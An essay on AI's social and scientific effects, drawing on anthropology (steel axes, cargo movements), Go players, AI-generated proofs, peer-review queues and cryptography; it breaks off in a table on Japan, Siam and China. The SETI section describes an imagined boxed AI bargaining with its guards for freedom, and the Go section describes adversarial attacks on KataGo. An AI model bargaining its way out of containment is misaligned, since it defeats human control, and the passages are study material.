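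Labour's falling share of income looks more worrying, but most of the decline came before anyone used language models at work. Pay and benefits made up about 58 per cent of gross domestic income in 1970. International Business Times reported in December that they made up 49.6 per cent in the third quarter, and that 2026 may be the first year below half in records going back to 1929. AI may have contributed recently by increasing the profits of chip makers and cloud companies, which lowers labour's share even if no worker loses a job. Total pay can also rise while labour's share falls. If total income grows by 10 per cent and the share falls from 50 to 48 per cent, workers as a group earn 5.6 per cent more.

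## Loss of status, authority and belief

New goods can change who commands respect, even when everyone gains from using them. In "Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians" (1952), the American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp argued that free steel axes were destroying an entire culture. Another anthropologist later went to see whether Sharp's prediction had come true, but that follow-up is less well known than Sharp's paper, which has been reprinted many times.

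### The steel axes of Cape York

Between 1933 and 1935 Sharp lived among the Yir Yoront and their neighbours, who hunted and gathered on the west coast of Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia. *Of acts and axes* (Taylor, 1984) goes through his argument step by step. The stone for Yir Yoront axes came from quarries about 650 kilometres to the south. A chain of trading partners passed the stone north and spears tipped with stingray spines south, and both became more valuable the farther they went. Partners met at large ceremonies, so trade gave people a reason to attend.

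Older men had the trading partners, so they made and owned the axes. Women and young men also used axes for essential tasks, but had to borrow them from an older male relative. Kinship determined whom they could ask, and each loan reminded both people of their rank. The axe was also a totem of the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan, one of the animals, objects or events that a clan claims through stories about ancestral beings. Many members took their names from the axe's myth, and only men of the clan could act it out.

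Missionaries then began supplying steel axes, which they sold in the mission store, paid as wages and gave to anyone they thought deserving, including women and children. Older men distrusted the missionaries and often went without, so some had to borrow axes from women or younger relatives. The new supply also disrupted trading partnerships and gave men less reason to go to the ceremonies. The missionaries became "bosses" who could direct a whole group regardless of age or kinship, which no Yir Yoront elder had ever done. Nobody knew which clan's myths should explain the steel axe. The stone axe belonged to the Iguana clan, but the Ghost clan had already claimed Europeans and many of their belongings.

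Sharp expected this last problem to destroy the culture. He believed that myths, land and social groups depended on one another so closely that a few serious shocks would make the whole system collapse. The steel axe, he wrote, was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He predicted that people would abandon their totemic beliefs entirely. Sorcery might increase, or people might become apathetic, as he had seen among Aboriginal groups farther south. Missionaries could then offer them a new religion.

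Some writers soon treated the collapse as a fact. In *The Revolution of the Ax*, Métraux reported that the tribe was in decline and its totemic system decadent. He also claimed that the axe had arrived without any other contact, which is wrong for Cape York. Drovers had killed about 30 Aboriginal people near the Mitchell River in the 1860s, and stockmen from nearby cattle stations reportedly kidnapped children to work for them.

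Métraux's South American cases also suggest that an axe has no fixed effect:

| People | How they got steel axes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chokleng, southern Brazil | They killed outsiders and took their tools | Jealous tribesmen wounded or killed the owners, and other tribes attacked |
| Siriono, eastern Bolivia | The anthropologist Allan Holmberg gave them some | They had more food and began to trade, but also drank more honey mead and quarrelled |
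| Tupari, western Brazil | They worked for rubber gatherers | They reported less hunger and jealousy, but caught diseases that killed many of them |

Among the Siriono, much of the trouble arose because some people had received axes and others had not. The older men in Sharp's study had a similar complaint. In both cases, the way newcomers distributed the axes caused harm that the axes alone would not necessarily have caused.

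### What happened at Edward River

In 1968 the anthropologist John Taylor began fieldwork at Edward River, a settlement of about 280 people that Anglican missionaries had founded thirty years earlier. Many of the peoples Sharp had studied lived there. Taylor recalls in *Goods and Gods* that the mission's records appeared to prove Sharp right. By 1967 the chaplains had baptised some 270 people, and in 1962 the superintendent had counted 4,824 communions, about 30 a year for each confirmed Christian.

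The state government took over from the church in 1967, and attendance at services soon fell sharply. Taylor found that adults and children could still name their main totems without hesitation. He also mapped totemic sites and could link them to Sharp's maps. Men still owned the axes, and women still had to borrow them.

People had also made new myths. In one, God tries to teach the ancestors to live like white people, but they find reading and writing too hard. They hand back the books, pencils and guns and go home with their spears. In another, two brothers set fire to a large hut full of sleeping people. Those who jump out first escape the flames and become white, while the others become darker the more they burn. Taylor thinks someone had added the few sentences about the origin of all races to an older story. Many people also identified the Christian God with Poonchr, an ancestral being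 who lived in the sky.

Some customs did disappear. The settlement held its last large initiation ceremony in 1946. People also stopped performing the rites meant to keep up the supply of wild food, since they now got most of their food from a shop. Other rituals changed to suit settlement life. Families used to abandon a hut after a death, but they could not do that with permanent government housing, so they invented a "house opening". Relatives wept and banged on the walls, everyone feasted, and dancers performed parts of the old initiation ceremonies. Another family could then move in.

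Taylor attributes Sharp's mistake to his list of more than 220 totems for one clan of about 40 people, which included thunder, ashes, sores and shame. Other clans shared fewer than 8 per cent of them. Lists like this for all 26 clans would total around 5,000 totems, close to a catalogue of everything in the world, and such a system would have had no place for thousands of foreign objects. But Taylor never obtained a list nearly as long. He argues that totems are labels for mythical events that took place at particular sites and justify a clan's claim to the land, so a steel axe with no myth does not threaten that claim.

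People at Edward River assumed that Europeans had "stories" of their own for European things, and nobody expected their own clans to explain everything. When alcohol caused trouble, people said they did not have its story and so did not yet know how to use it. In 1971 one of Taylor's closest informants visited Brisbane and was puzzled by its tall buildings until they drove over a huge steel bridge. Taylor told him it was called the Story Bridge (after a public servant named Story). The visitor decided it must have grown out of the ground like a mangrove, and he enjoyed the rest of the city without being puzzled again.

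In Taylor's view, the anxiety Sharp saw in the 1930s was mostly about getting a steady supply of European goods, and people solved that problem by inviting the Anglicans to set up a mission. Taylor's evidence has gaps. He did not record totems from the clan with the long list, so its members may have forgotten some. Only some of the Yir Yoront had moved to Edward River, while the rest lived at Kowanyama, an older mission. Still, Sharp's prediction applied to all the groups he had studied, and it failed for those Taylor met.

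People kept their beliefs much better than their authority. Outsiders ran the settlement and organised its workers into gangs, whose official chain of command conflicted with the authority of relatives. By the late 1980s Edward River had widespread alcohol abuse, rape, neglect of children and old people, and fights that often ended in killings. Taylor does not try to explain these problems, but he writes that tradition had no remedy for them. Sharp was right to expect serious trouble, but it arose among people who had kept their totemic beliefs, so the loss of those beliefs cannot explain it.

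### Cargo movements

The other famous example of contact throwing beliefs into confusion comes from Melanesia, the island region that stretches from New Guinea to Fiji. In the usual account of a "cargo cult", a prophet announces that ancestors or other powerful beings will soon bring "cargo", the Pidgin word for supplies, and followers prepare by dancing, drilling like soldiers and raising flags. Westerners often tell the story as a joke about people who copy the outward signs of a technology without understanding how it works.

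The term "cargo cult" began as an insult. Lindstrom's *Cargo cults* (2018) traces it to a letter in a colonial news magazine in November 1945. The letter's writer worried that the war, liberal government and Christian talk of equality would unsettle local people. Anthropologists adopted the term and also applied it to earlier events, such as those around Vailala in Papua, where people had expected their dead ancestors to arrive by steamship. One author counted 185 such movements.

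Writers explained cargo cults differently depending on what they thought cargo meant. Lucy Mair attributed the cults to hopeless envy of European wealth. Peter Lawrence pointed to the Melanesian belief that gardens and goods always required the help of spirits as well as human work. Others blamed colonial rule. Kenelm Burridge, who worked in New Guinea in the 1950s, thought people wanted moral renewal above all, because Australians treated them like animals or children. Several anthropologists now reject the label "cargo cult", arguing that it lumps together unrelated movements and makes political demands look like delusion.

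The critics' strongest case is Maasina Rule, a movement that began in 1944 on Malaita in the Solomon Islands, then a British protectorate. Many Malaitan men were working for the Allied forces on nearby islands, where American servicemen, some of them black, treated them decently and gave them political advice. According to the Solomon Islands Historical Encyclopaedia's *Maasina Rule*, the leaders wanted bigger and cleaner villages, better farming, written local law and control of their own affairs. By 1946 an estimated 95 per cent of Malaitans supported them.

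Malaitans made up over 60 per cent of the protectorate's plantation workers, so their refusal to leave home for work hurt the plantations. They asked for a minimum wage of £12 a month and set up their own courts. The British arrested the leaders under laws of 1799 and 1817 and later jailed thousands of their followers. Most queued peacefully to be arrested, and the prison camps needed no fences because nobody ran away. In 1953 the government accepted an elected island council, most of whose members had led the resistance.

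Some Malaitans hoped that the Americans would free them, and some had millenarian expectations of a sudden and total transformation of the world. But officials often exaggerated or invented this side of the movement, and later scholars relied on their reports. *Colonialism, Maasina Rule, and the Origins of Malaitan Kastom*, David Akin's 2013 history, argues that the movement's ideology rested on a conviction that only Malaitans could properly plan their own future. Brian Murdoch objects that calling Maasina Rule anti-colonial politics assumes a single organised movement, which the evidence may not support.

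The critics should not explain away the religion. Followers of the Paliau Movement in the Admiralty Islands destroyed their property because they believed Christ and the dead were about to arrive with ships, planes and tinned food. The movement also urged villages to pool their gardens and fishing grounds, and its founder, Paliau Maloat, won a seat in the territory's parliament in 1968. Parts of the movement later became a church and a political group. The John Frum movement on the island of Tanna, which predicted American help, also lasted for decades. Its members' idea of cargo shifted from goods and money to local autonomy and then to development projects.

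Politicians and programmers still use "cargo cult" as a term of abuse, as Lindstrom (2013) documents in *Even More Strange Stories of Desire*. Applying the term to people's hopes for AI or aliens would risk repeating the colonial officials' mistake. On Malaita, an official who heard only the talk of ships would have missed the demand for higher wages.

### Whether superior minds would demoralise everyone

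In *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2005), the theoretical physicist Beatriz Gato-Rivera argues that open contact with a far superior civilisation would destroy ours. She reasons that people need to believe they can make progress and build the future, and that meeting beings far better at everything would leave them, scientists most of all, feeling "worthless and stupid". The Brookings warning of 1960 did not offer this psychological explanation.

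She argues that people would first think less of themselves and then lose the will to do what their society needs, but she offers no evidence for either step. One of her own examples counts against the second. She imagines that the visitors live for 1,000 years and that humans all over the world demonstrate for the right to do the same. People who march for something still believe they deserve it, as the Malaitans did.

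The people of Edward River provide a partial test of the first step. They had met outsiders with aircraft, guns and antibiotics, and in their own myth reading was too hard for their ancestors. This was no disgrace in the myth, since the ancestors went home and lived by the spear as God told them to. People asked for Western medicine at the clinic because it worked, but they still believed that broken taboos and sorcery caused most illness, though they could imagine that other peoples' illnesses had other causes. Taylor found that the nurses were the ones who became discouraged. Patients stopped taking antibiotics as soon as they felt better and ignored advice about diet, and few nurses stayed longer than two years.

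People at Edward River could protect their self-respect by treating European knowledge as belonging to Europeans. A mathematician whose problem an AI system has solved would find this harder, because the system's proof follows the same rules as the one the mathematician was trying to produce. People might find it easier to regard an alien science as somebody else's, at least until they began to depend on it.

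Humiliating treatment seems to have done more harm in Melanesia than the sight of superior machines. Meeting the Americans encouraged Malaitans to demand self-government, even though the Americans had far more equipment than the British administrators. Burridge found that people resented being treated as inferiors. If this is right, highly capable newcomers who were polite and shared power might damage morale less than much less capable ones who gave orders.

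None of these cases can show what would happen if the newcomers were more intelligent. Europeans had better tools and more schooling than the Yir Yoront, but they were not more intelligent, and a Yir Yoront child could in principle have learned to fly a plane. Gato-Rivera imagines a gap in intelligence wider than the one between humans and gorillas, which schooling would not close.

### People whose skills AI has matched

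AI is a closer test, because it already outperforms the best humans at some skills they spent their lives learning. The Go champion Lee Sedol lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, calling AI "an entity that cannot be defeated". He later said he could no longer enjoy the game. But most professionals kept playing, and Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that their moves had improved after AlphaGo. More people play chess online than ever, although computers have beaten world champions since 1997.

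Games may be a misleadingly hopeful example, because spectators pay to watch people compete even when machines perform better. A client who needs a contract translated usually cares only about the translation, so a translator whom AI has overtaken can lose both income and the satisfaction of being good at something.

In 2025 Suqing Wu and colleagues reported four online experiments on motivation in *Scientific Reports*, with more than 3,500 participants. People did a task such as writing an email or a performance review, some of them with help from generative AI, and then did a different task alone. Those who had used AI did better on the first task. When they then worked alone, their interest in the work fell by an average of 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent, though they felt more in control. The loss of interest may reflect the contrast between easy and hard work rather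 than wounded pride. The experiments were too short to show whether people get used to the change.

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, published in December 2025, covers a longer period of AI use. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers that August and interviewed 53. Many enjoyed taking on work they could not have done before. Some missed writing code themselves, while others realised they had always cared about the result rather than the coding. A few worried that they were making themselves irrelevant. These are well-paid people who chose to build AI, so their morale is probably better than that of a freelance illustrator who has lost half her clients.

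The most striking figure in circulation cannot be used as evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper, reported that 82 per cent of scientists at a company became less satisfied with their work after it introduced AI. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data.

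An experiment from January 2026 suggests that people's morale may depend partly on how they use AI. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, against 67 per cent for the others, and some of its members said they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the test than those who only had it write the code. The groups were small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious programmers may have learned more anyway.

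## What happens to science and expertise when answers come from outside

A field of science, like the programmers learning a new library, can study the answers it gets from outside or simply use them. Its experts may check and master new knowledge, as medieval Europeans did with Greek astronomy. They may rely on a result without knowing why it is true. Or they may receive something harmful, such as a method for breaking the encryption that protects bank transfers.

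### Greek science in medieval Europe

In a chapter of Vakoch's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2014), the historian Steven Dick suggests that the spread of ideas may be a better model than conquest for contact by radio signal. His main example is how Greek science reached Western Europe through Arabic. He has argued since 1993 that conquest is the wrong comparison, because neither people nor germs would arrive with the signal.

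After the Roman Empire fell in the west, scholars there lost most Greek scientific works and the ability to read them. Byzantine scholars kept the texts, and scholars in the Islamic world translated them into Arabic and spent centuries extending them. In the twelfth century, Latin translators went to Spain and Sicily looking for these works. Gerard of Cremona went to Toledo to find Ptolemy's astronomy and translated about 70 works before he died in 1187.

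Scholars then absorbed the translated works mostly at universities. A church council banned lectures on Aristotle's natural philosophy in Paris in 1210, but by 1255 the university's arts faculty required students to study it. Students learned by arguing for and against a statement in public, which trained them to look for weak points. In 1543, about four centuries after the translations began, Copernicus and Vesalius published the books that started to replace Greek astronomy and anatomy.

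This was an unusually easy case. In another chapter of Vakoch's book, the anthropologist Ben Finney and the historian Jerry Bentley give the comparison "a highly qualified maybe". The Greeks, their translators and their Latin readers had closely related cultures and could learn one another's languages. Readers could also ask living experts about difficult passages. The authors were long dead, so they could not demand anything in return for more books.

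Finney thought the Maya script was a better test. In the 1820s, explorers began to describe Maya ruins covered in unknown signs. By the 1860s a French priest, Brasseur de Bourbourg, had worked out the basics of the numbers and the calendar, which is the kind of material SETI scientists expect to understand first. This early success held scholars back, because it encouraged them to think the other signs stood for ideas rather than speech. They thought one carved altar showed a congress of astronomers, when it shows 16 kings. Progress sped up after 1952, when the Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov showed that the signs stood for sounds and parts of words, which people could match with living Mayan languages.

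When Finney presented this case at a conference in 1994, audience members lectured him on prime numbers. They believed that any civilisation with radio must share our mathematics and physics, and that senders who wanted to be understood would begin with a primer. Their reply is partly fair, because Maya scribes, unlike such senders, were not writing for strangers. But a reader who has learned the senders' symbols for carbon and for a boiling point is still far from understanding their biology or politics. Dick's comparison therefore works best for mathematics and physics, and even there decipherment could take decades.

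AI systems don't pose this problem, since they can answer questions in English. They differ from the Greek texts mainly in how quickly new work arrives. Gerard translated about two works a year, whereas OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on a single day in October 2026.

### Proofs that nobody has explained yet

Those papers deal with 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, at a cost that the same paper very roughly estimates at 100 to 1,000 dollars.

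Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a shape can be if it has room for a needle pointing in every direction. The models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it was in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

A computer can check a Lean proof because every step has to follow from a short list of logical rules. People can therefore be certain that a result is true without understanding why. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n²: 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2², 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², and so on. To prove it, suppose the rule holds for the first n odd numbers. The next one is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the rule also holds for n + 1. This leaves no doubt, but a reader may still wonder what odd numbers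 have to do with squares. A picture of an n by n square of dots explains the connection. Making the square one dot wider and taller takes n dots along one side, n along an adjacent side and one in the corner between them, which is 2n + 1 in total. Someone who has seen the picture can try the same idea on cubes.

A long proof may not help people understand why its result is true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Many mathematicians disliked the proof because it gave them little sense of why four was enough. Georges Gonthier's machine-checked version of 2005 removed any doubt about correctness, but it still relied on a computer to check hundreds of cases.

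The quantum computing theorist Henry Yuen had a similar reaction to one of OpenAI's results in his field. He complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the AI wrote at length about routine preliminaries and introduced the crucial idea deep in the paper as if it were obvious. The result has a Lean proof, "but that doesn't give me any understanding", he writes.

Understanding matters because people use it to find the next result. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them could do all sorts of new things, some of them practical. He adds that people could leave the understanding to AI. Researchers who did so would keep getting answers, but they would depend on the AI to tell them how those answers could be used.

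Experts can absorb some of these proofs quickly. Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* describes how Dana Moshkovitz studied the AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate solutions. She worked with an AI model and several leading specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. Within about a month she was giving two-hour talks on the proof. Medieval Europe took far longer to absorb Aristotle, but understanding this one result out of hundreds took some of the field's best people.

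In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" and says it has asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who gather groups to study them. The announcement includes a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Computer scientists had used this assumption for years to show that various problems have no fast solution. Their reasoning is still valid, but it relies on a false assumption, so specialists have to work out which of those problems might be easier than they thought.

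### Asking authors to show that they understand

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, now asks authors for evidence that they understand their papers. STOC's programme committee argues in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each person may be an author on at most five submissions, and all submissions are public and name their authors. Authors may use AI but must disclose substantial use.

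Each paper also needs a 20–30 minute video in which a human author explains the main ideas and difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk, even if the proof is good. This is a remarkable rule for a mathematical subject, since a correct proof used to be the one thing an unknown or inarticulate author could rely on.

The rules have not kept submissions down. The two previous conferences received about 800 each, and in November STOC listed 1,665 for 2027. A limit of five makes no difference to someone who would once have submitted one paper and now submits three. The videos may do more to improve quality, but an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask a question.

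Hiring may be a better place to test understanding, because interviewers can ask questions. *How Will We Judge?* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, discusses a proposal from a group of theory faculty. They want hiring committees to consider at most three works that a candidate has produced since July 2026, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. This would remove the reward for volume, but it would also favour people who published a lot before July, since a student who starts now could never submit more than three works.

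### What Go players learned

Go players have lived with superhuman programs since AlphaGo's victory in 2016, so they offer a longer record. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong program to judge 5.8 million moves played by professionals from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades before AlphaGo, but improved after it. Players also tried previously unrecorded moves more often, and those moves were better than earlier novelties had been.

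In an earlier paper, Shin and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly after late 2017, when players could run an open program at home and see how it rated each alternative move. Watching AlphaGo's games had not been enough. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues later found that younger professionals gained more than older ones, and that most of the gain came in the opening, where players can prepare in advance.

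Researchers have also tried to extract ideas from a program and teach them to people. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts missing from human games and turned them into puzzles for four grandmasters. All four solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's answers. The study had four participants and no comparison group, so it shows only that such teaching may be possible.

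The programs had a serious flaw that years of study had not revealed. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games even when KataGo was playing at a superhuman level. It let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, apparently before KataGo detected the threat. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top program. A 2024 follow-up study tested three defences, and new attacks defeated all of them.

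Go is easy to learn from AI because every game ends in a clear win or loss. But a doctor who follows an AI's advice may never find out whether another treatment would have worked better. If a medical AI had a flaw, doctors would need enough knowledge of their own to suspect it.

### Messages that nobody can prove safe

A message from space could be dangerous to read. The physicist Richard Carrigan asked in *Do Potential SETI Signals Need to Be Decontaminated?* (2006) whether a signal might carry something like a computer virus. The SETI@home project was then sending telescope data to volunteers' home computers, and Carrigan wanted safeguards before anyone passed on a real message. Aliens who had never seen our machines could still send a working virus if the message also described a simple computer to run it and curious humans built that computer.

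Michael Hippke and John Learned developed the argument in a 2018 paper subtitled *Message decontamination is impossible*. They imagine a message that offers a galactic library in the form of an AI, with instructions for running it. People might run it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI could still talk to its guards and might offer them a cure for cancer in return for a little more freedom.

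Computer science supports part of this argument. No inspection program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it will do harm. If one could, an attacker could write a program that runs the inspector on itself, then does harm if the verdict is "harmless" and stops if the verdict is "harmful". Either verdict would be wrong. An inspector could reject everything it cannot prove harmless, but it would then reject most complicated programs, including many safe ones. Inspecting code also cannot predict how people will act, such as what a guard will do when someone offers to save their child.

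Several things could limit the danger of a message from outside. Vakoch points out that telescopes collect faint signals over long periods, which may smooth out the message's content and leave only evidence that somebody is there. Readers can also print a message and study it on paper, which keeps any software in it from running, though a blueprint could still be dangerous. A message that contains only a few lines of arithmetic has little room for hidden content.

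Hippke and Learned thought the risk was very small and the possible benefit very large, and they encouraged people to read a message. This is more sensible than their title suggests, because people also accept new medicines without being certain they are safe. A quarantine might be impossible to enforce, because under the SETI declaration of 2026 discoverers should publish their data, and anyone with a copy could run a program hidden in it.

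### New attacks on lattice cryptography

True mathematical statements can also threaten security, as an AI's work on cryptography showed in November 2026. Banks, governments and web browsers are moving to codes meant to resist quantum computers, which could break many older codes. Several of the new codes use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Anyone can pick a grid point and shift it slightly, but finding the original point is very hard without a secret description of the grid. Some lattices have extra structure, which makes the codes faster but might help attackers.

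On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found. Three of them support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which lies between practical and hopeless:

| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Type of growth | Steps when n = 1,024 |
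|---|---|---|
| n³ | Polynomial | 2³⁰, about a billion |
| n raised to the power log₂ n | Quasi-polynomial | 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ |
| 2ⁿ | Exponential | 2¹⁰²⁴, about 10³⁰⁸ |

These formulas illustrate the types of growth, not the actual attack. A laptop can run a billion steps in seconds, while 10³⁰ steps are still far beyond any computer. But an improvement that lowered the exponent could make a quasi-polynomial attack practical, whereas an exponential attack would remain impractical at large sizes.

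The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main US standards based on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to keep moving to the new codes. This makes sense because the older codes are already known to be vulnerable to a large quantum computer. On 3 December the US standards agency NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

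The same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of separate discoveries about codes already in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders could not assess those discoveries because they were secret. Anthropic's papers had machine-checked proofs, so the panel could concentrate on what the mathematics meant for real systems instead of spending months establishing that it was right.

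Replacing an encryption standard would take much longer than assessing an attack on it. NIST began its search for quantum-resistant codes in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. If an AI broke one of them, people would need a replacement within months, and anyone who had stored messages encrypted with the broken standard could then read them.

### When claims arrive faster than reviews

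Peer review, in which experts check one another's work before publication, depends on experts checking work as fast as it arrives. Suppose that a group of reviewers can check an average of 100 claims a month and that claims arrive at random. In the standard model of a single queue, the average time from submission to verdict is 1/(100 − a) months, where a is the average number of claims arriving each month.

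| Claims arriving each month | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 days |
| 80 | 1.5 days |
| 95 | 6 days |
| 99 | 30 days |
| 160 | No stable average: after a year, 720 claims are waiting and a new one takes over 7 months |

At 80 claims a month the reviewers look comfortably ahead. If the number doubles, as it did at STOC, the queue never stops growing.

A conference has to announce its decisions on a fixed date, so it cannot let papers wait. STOC closed submissions on 2 November and will notify authors on 1 February, 91 days later. If every paper needs three reviews, each of the 99 committee members is responsible for about 50 reviews, or one every two days. With 800 papers, each member would have been responsible for about 24. Committee members can ask colleagues to help, but other conferences need reviewers too. The machine-learning conference ICLR received 60,000 submissions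 for 2027, up from 20,000 a year earlier.

Reviewers who have less time for each paper will miss more mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submitted papers are wrong. If reviewers catch 90 of these and accept everything else, about 1 per cent of the accepted papers are wrong. If they catch only 60, the share rises to more than 4 per cent, and other researchers may build on those papers before anyone notices the mistakes.

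AI can add to reviewers' capacity. STOC's *Automated Pre-Submission Feedback* describes how authors could get feedback from a version of Google's Gemini before submitting to the 2026 conference. STOC's reviewers may now use AI too. But if similar models write and check papers, they may overlook the same mistakes, much as KataGo presumably played millions of games against itself without learning to protect its ring of stones.

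Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, warn that critical review of AI by humans could become obsolete. They propose AI systems that make claims others can test, technical records of where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's ability to think without AI. They offer no evidence yet that these measures would work. All of them work for Google, which sells AI systems.

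### What a proof checker can and cannot repair

In mathematics, machine-checked proof removes much of the queue of results waiting to be checked. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how quickly this happened. In September 2026, a team of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of checkable code. By November, the same task took 30 hours. The company Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument had grown to more than 500 pages by November 2026, when a formal check confirmed it.

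Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of OpenAI's October results had a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Within days of releasing the results, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in advanced mathematics.

Even a complete check guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, so someone has to confirm that this is the statement people care about. For whole numbers from 0 upwards, for example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, because that system has no negative numbers. A careless translator could therefore get Lean to accept that n − (n + 1) is always 0. Such errors can be hard to spot in a long list of definitions, but checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof. One of the October papers, on the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages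 long, and its formal statement takes nine lines.

A proof checker also cannot determine which of 372 results deserves a month of Moshkovitz's time. The *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026), open until January, asks the community of another theory conference whether selecting the best work should remain one of the conference's priorities, alongside spreading understanding and introducing young researchers to the field.

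Most scientific claims cannot be proved from definitions. Whether a drug prevents strokes depends on what happens to patients, so it has to be tested on them. If an AI proposed 1,000 promising drugs in an afternoon and a country's hospitals could run 50 large trials a year, testing them all would take 20 years. Doctors would have to decide which to test first, probably on the AI's advice.

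## Why some governments kept control and others lost it

A government that follows its advisers on every important question has given up control, even if its ministers stay in office. Many Asian and African governments reached this point in the nineteenth century, usually after a military defeat or a bankruptcy. Japan, Siam (now Thailand) and China under the Qing dynasty avoided it to different degrees. All three had to sign humiliating treaties with industrial powers, and their later histories help show what a weaker government can do to keep control.

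### Japan, Siam and Qing China

The shogun, a military ruler who governed Japan in the emperor's name, restricted Dutch merchants to Nagasaki but made them report on events abroad. His officials therefore knew that Britain had defeated China in 1842, and the Dutch told them in 1852 that an American fleet was coming. Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships in July 1853, and Japan agreed to open two ports the next year. In 1858 it signed treaties with five powers that limited Japan's tariffs and let those powers' consuls, rather than Japanese courts, try their citizens for crimes.

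These concessions discredited the shogun. In January 1868 samurai (hereditary warriors) from the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū took power in the name of the young emperor Meiji, and the civil war that followed killed about 8,000 people. Although samurai themselves, the new leaders abolished the domains in 1871, introduced conscription and a national land tax in 1873, and ended the samurai's stipends in 1876. Satsuma's samurai rebelled the next year. The government defeated them, but more than 6,000 of its soldiers and a similar number of rebels died, and the war cost most of a year's tax revenue.

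Many of Japan's leaders spent 1872 and much of 1873 touring American and European factories, schools and parliaments. The government also hired foreign engineers, doctors and teachers on fixed contracts, and replaced them once Japanese staff had learned the work. Foreign residents lost their exemption from Japanese courts in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

Siam avoided a war at first. King Mongkut, who read English and had watched Britain defeat Burma and China, accepted a British treaty in 1855. It capped import duties at 3 per cent, ended most royal trading monopolies and put British subjects under their own consul. In July 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok in a fight that probably killed fewer than 20 people. Siam then gave up its claims east of the Mekong, which cover most of modern Laos. It ceded more land to France in 1904 and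 1907, and four Malay states to Britain in 1909.

In Siam, Mongkut's son Chulalongkorn replaced hereditary provincial lords with salaried officials. Government revenue rose from about 15 million baht in 1892 to about 57 million in 1907. These changes provoked revolts in the provinces, and in 1902 troops killed about 200 rebels in a single battle in the north-east. Siam stayed independent, but foreigners kept some legal privileges there until the late 1930s.

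China suffered far more. After losing its first war with Britain, in 1839–42, it ceded Hong Kong, paid 21 million silver dollars and opened five ports to British traders. In 1860, at the end of a second war, British and French troops burned the emperor's Summer Palace. Meanwhile, the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64 killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people, mostly through hunger and disease. To defeat the rebels, the court let provincial leaders raise their own armies and taxes.

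Qing officials built arsenals and shipyards from the 1860s, but Japan still defeated China in 1894–95. Japan took Taiwan and 200 million taels of silver, more than twice the Qing government's yearly revenue. After the Boxer uprising against foreigners, eight powers occupied Beijing in 1900, and China had to promise to pay another 450 million taels. The court rebuilt its schools, army and ministries only after this, and the dynasty fell in 1912.

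### What historians think made the difference

| | Japan | Siam | Qing China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 11 years between China's defeat and Perry's arrival | 13 years between China's defeat and the British treaty | Little before 1839, but half a century before the defeat of 1895 |
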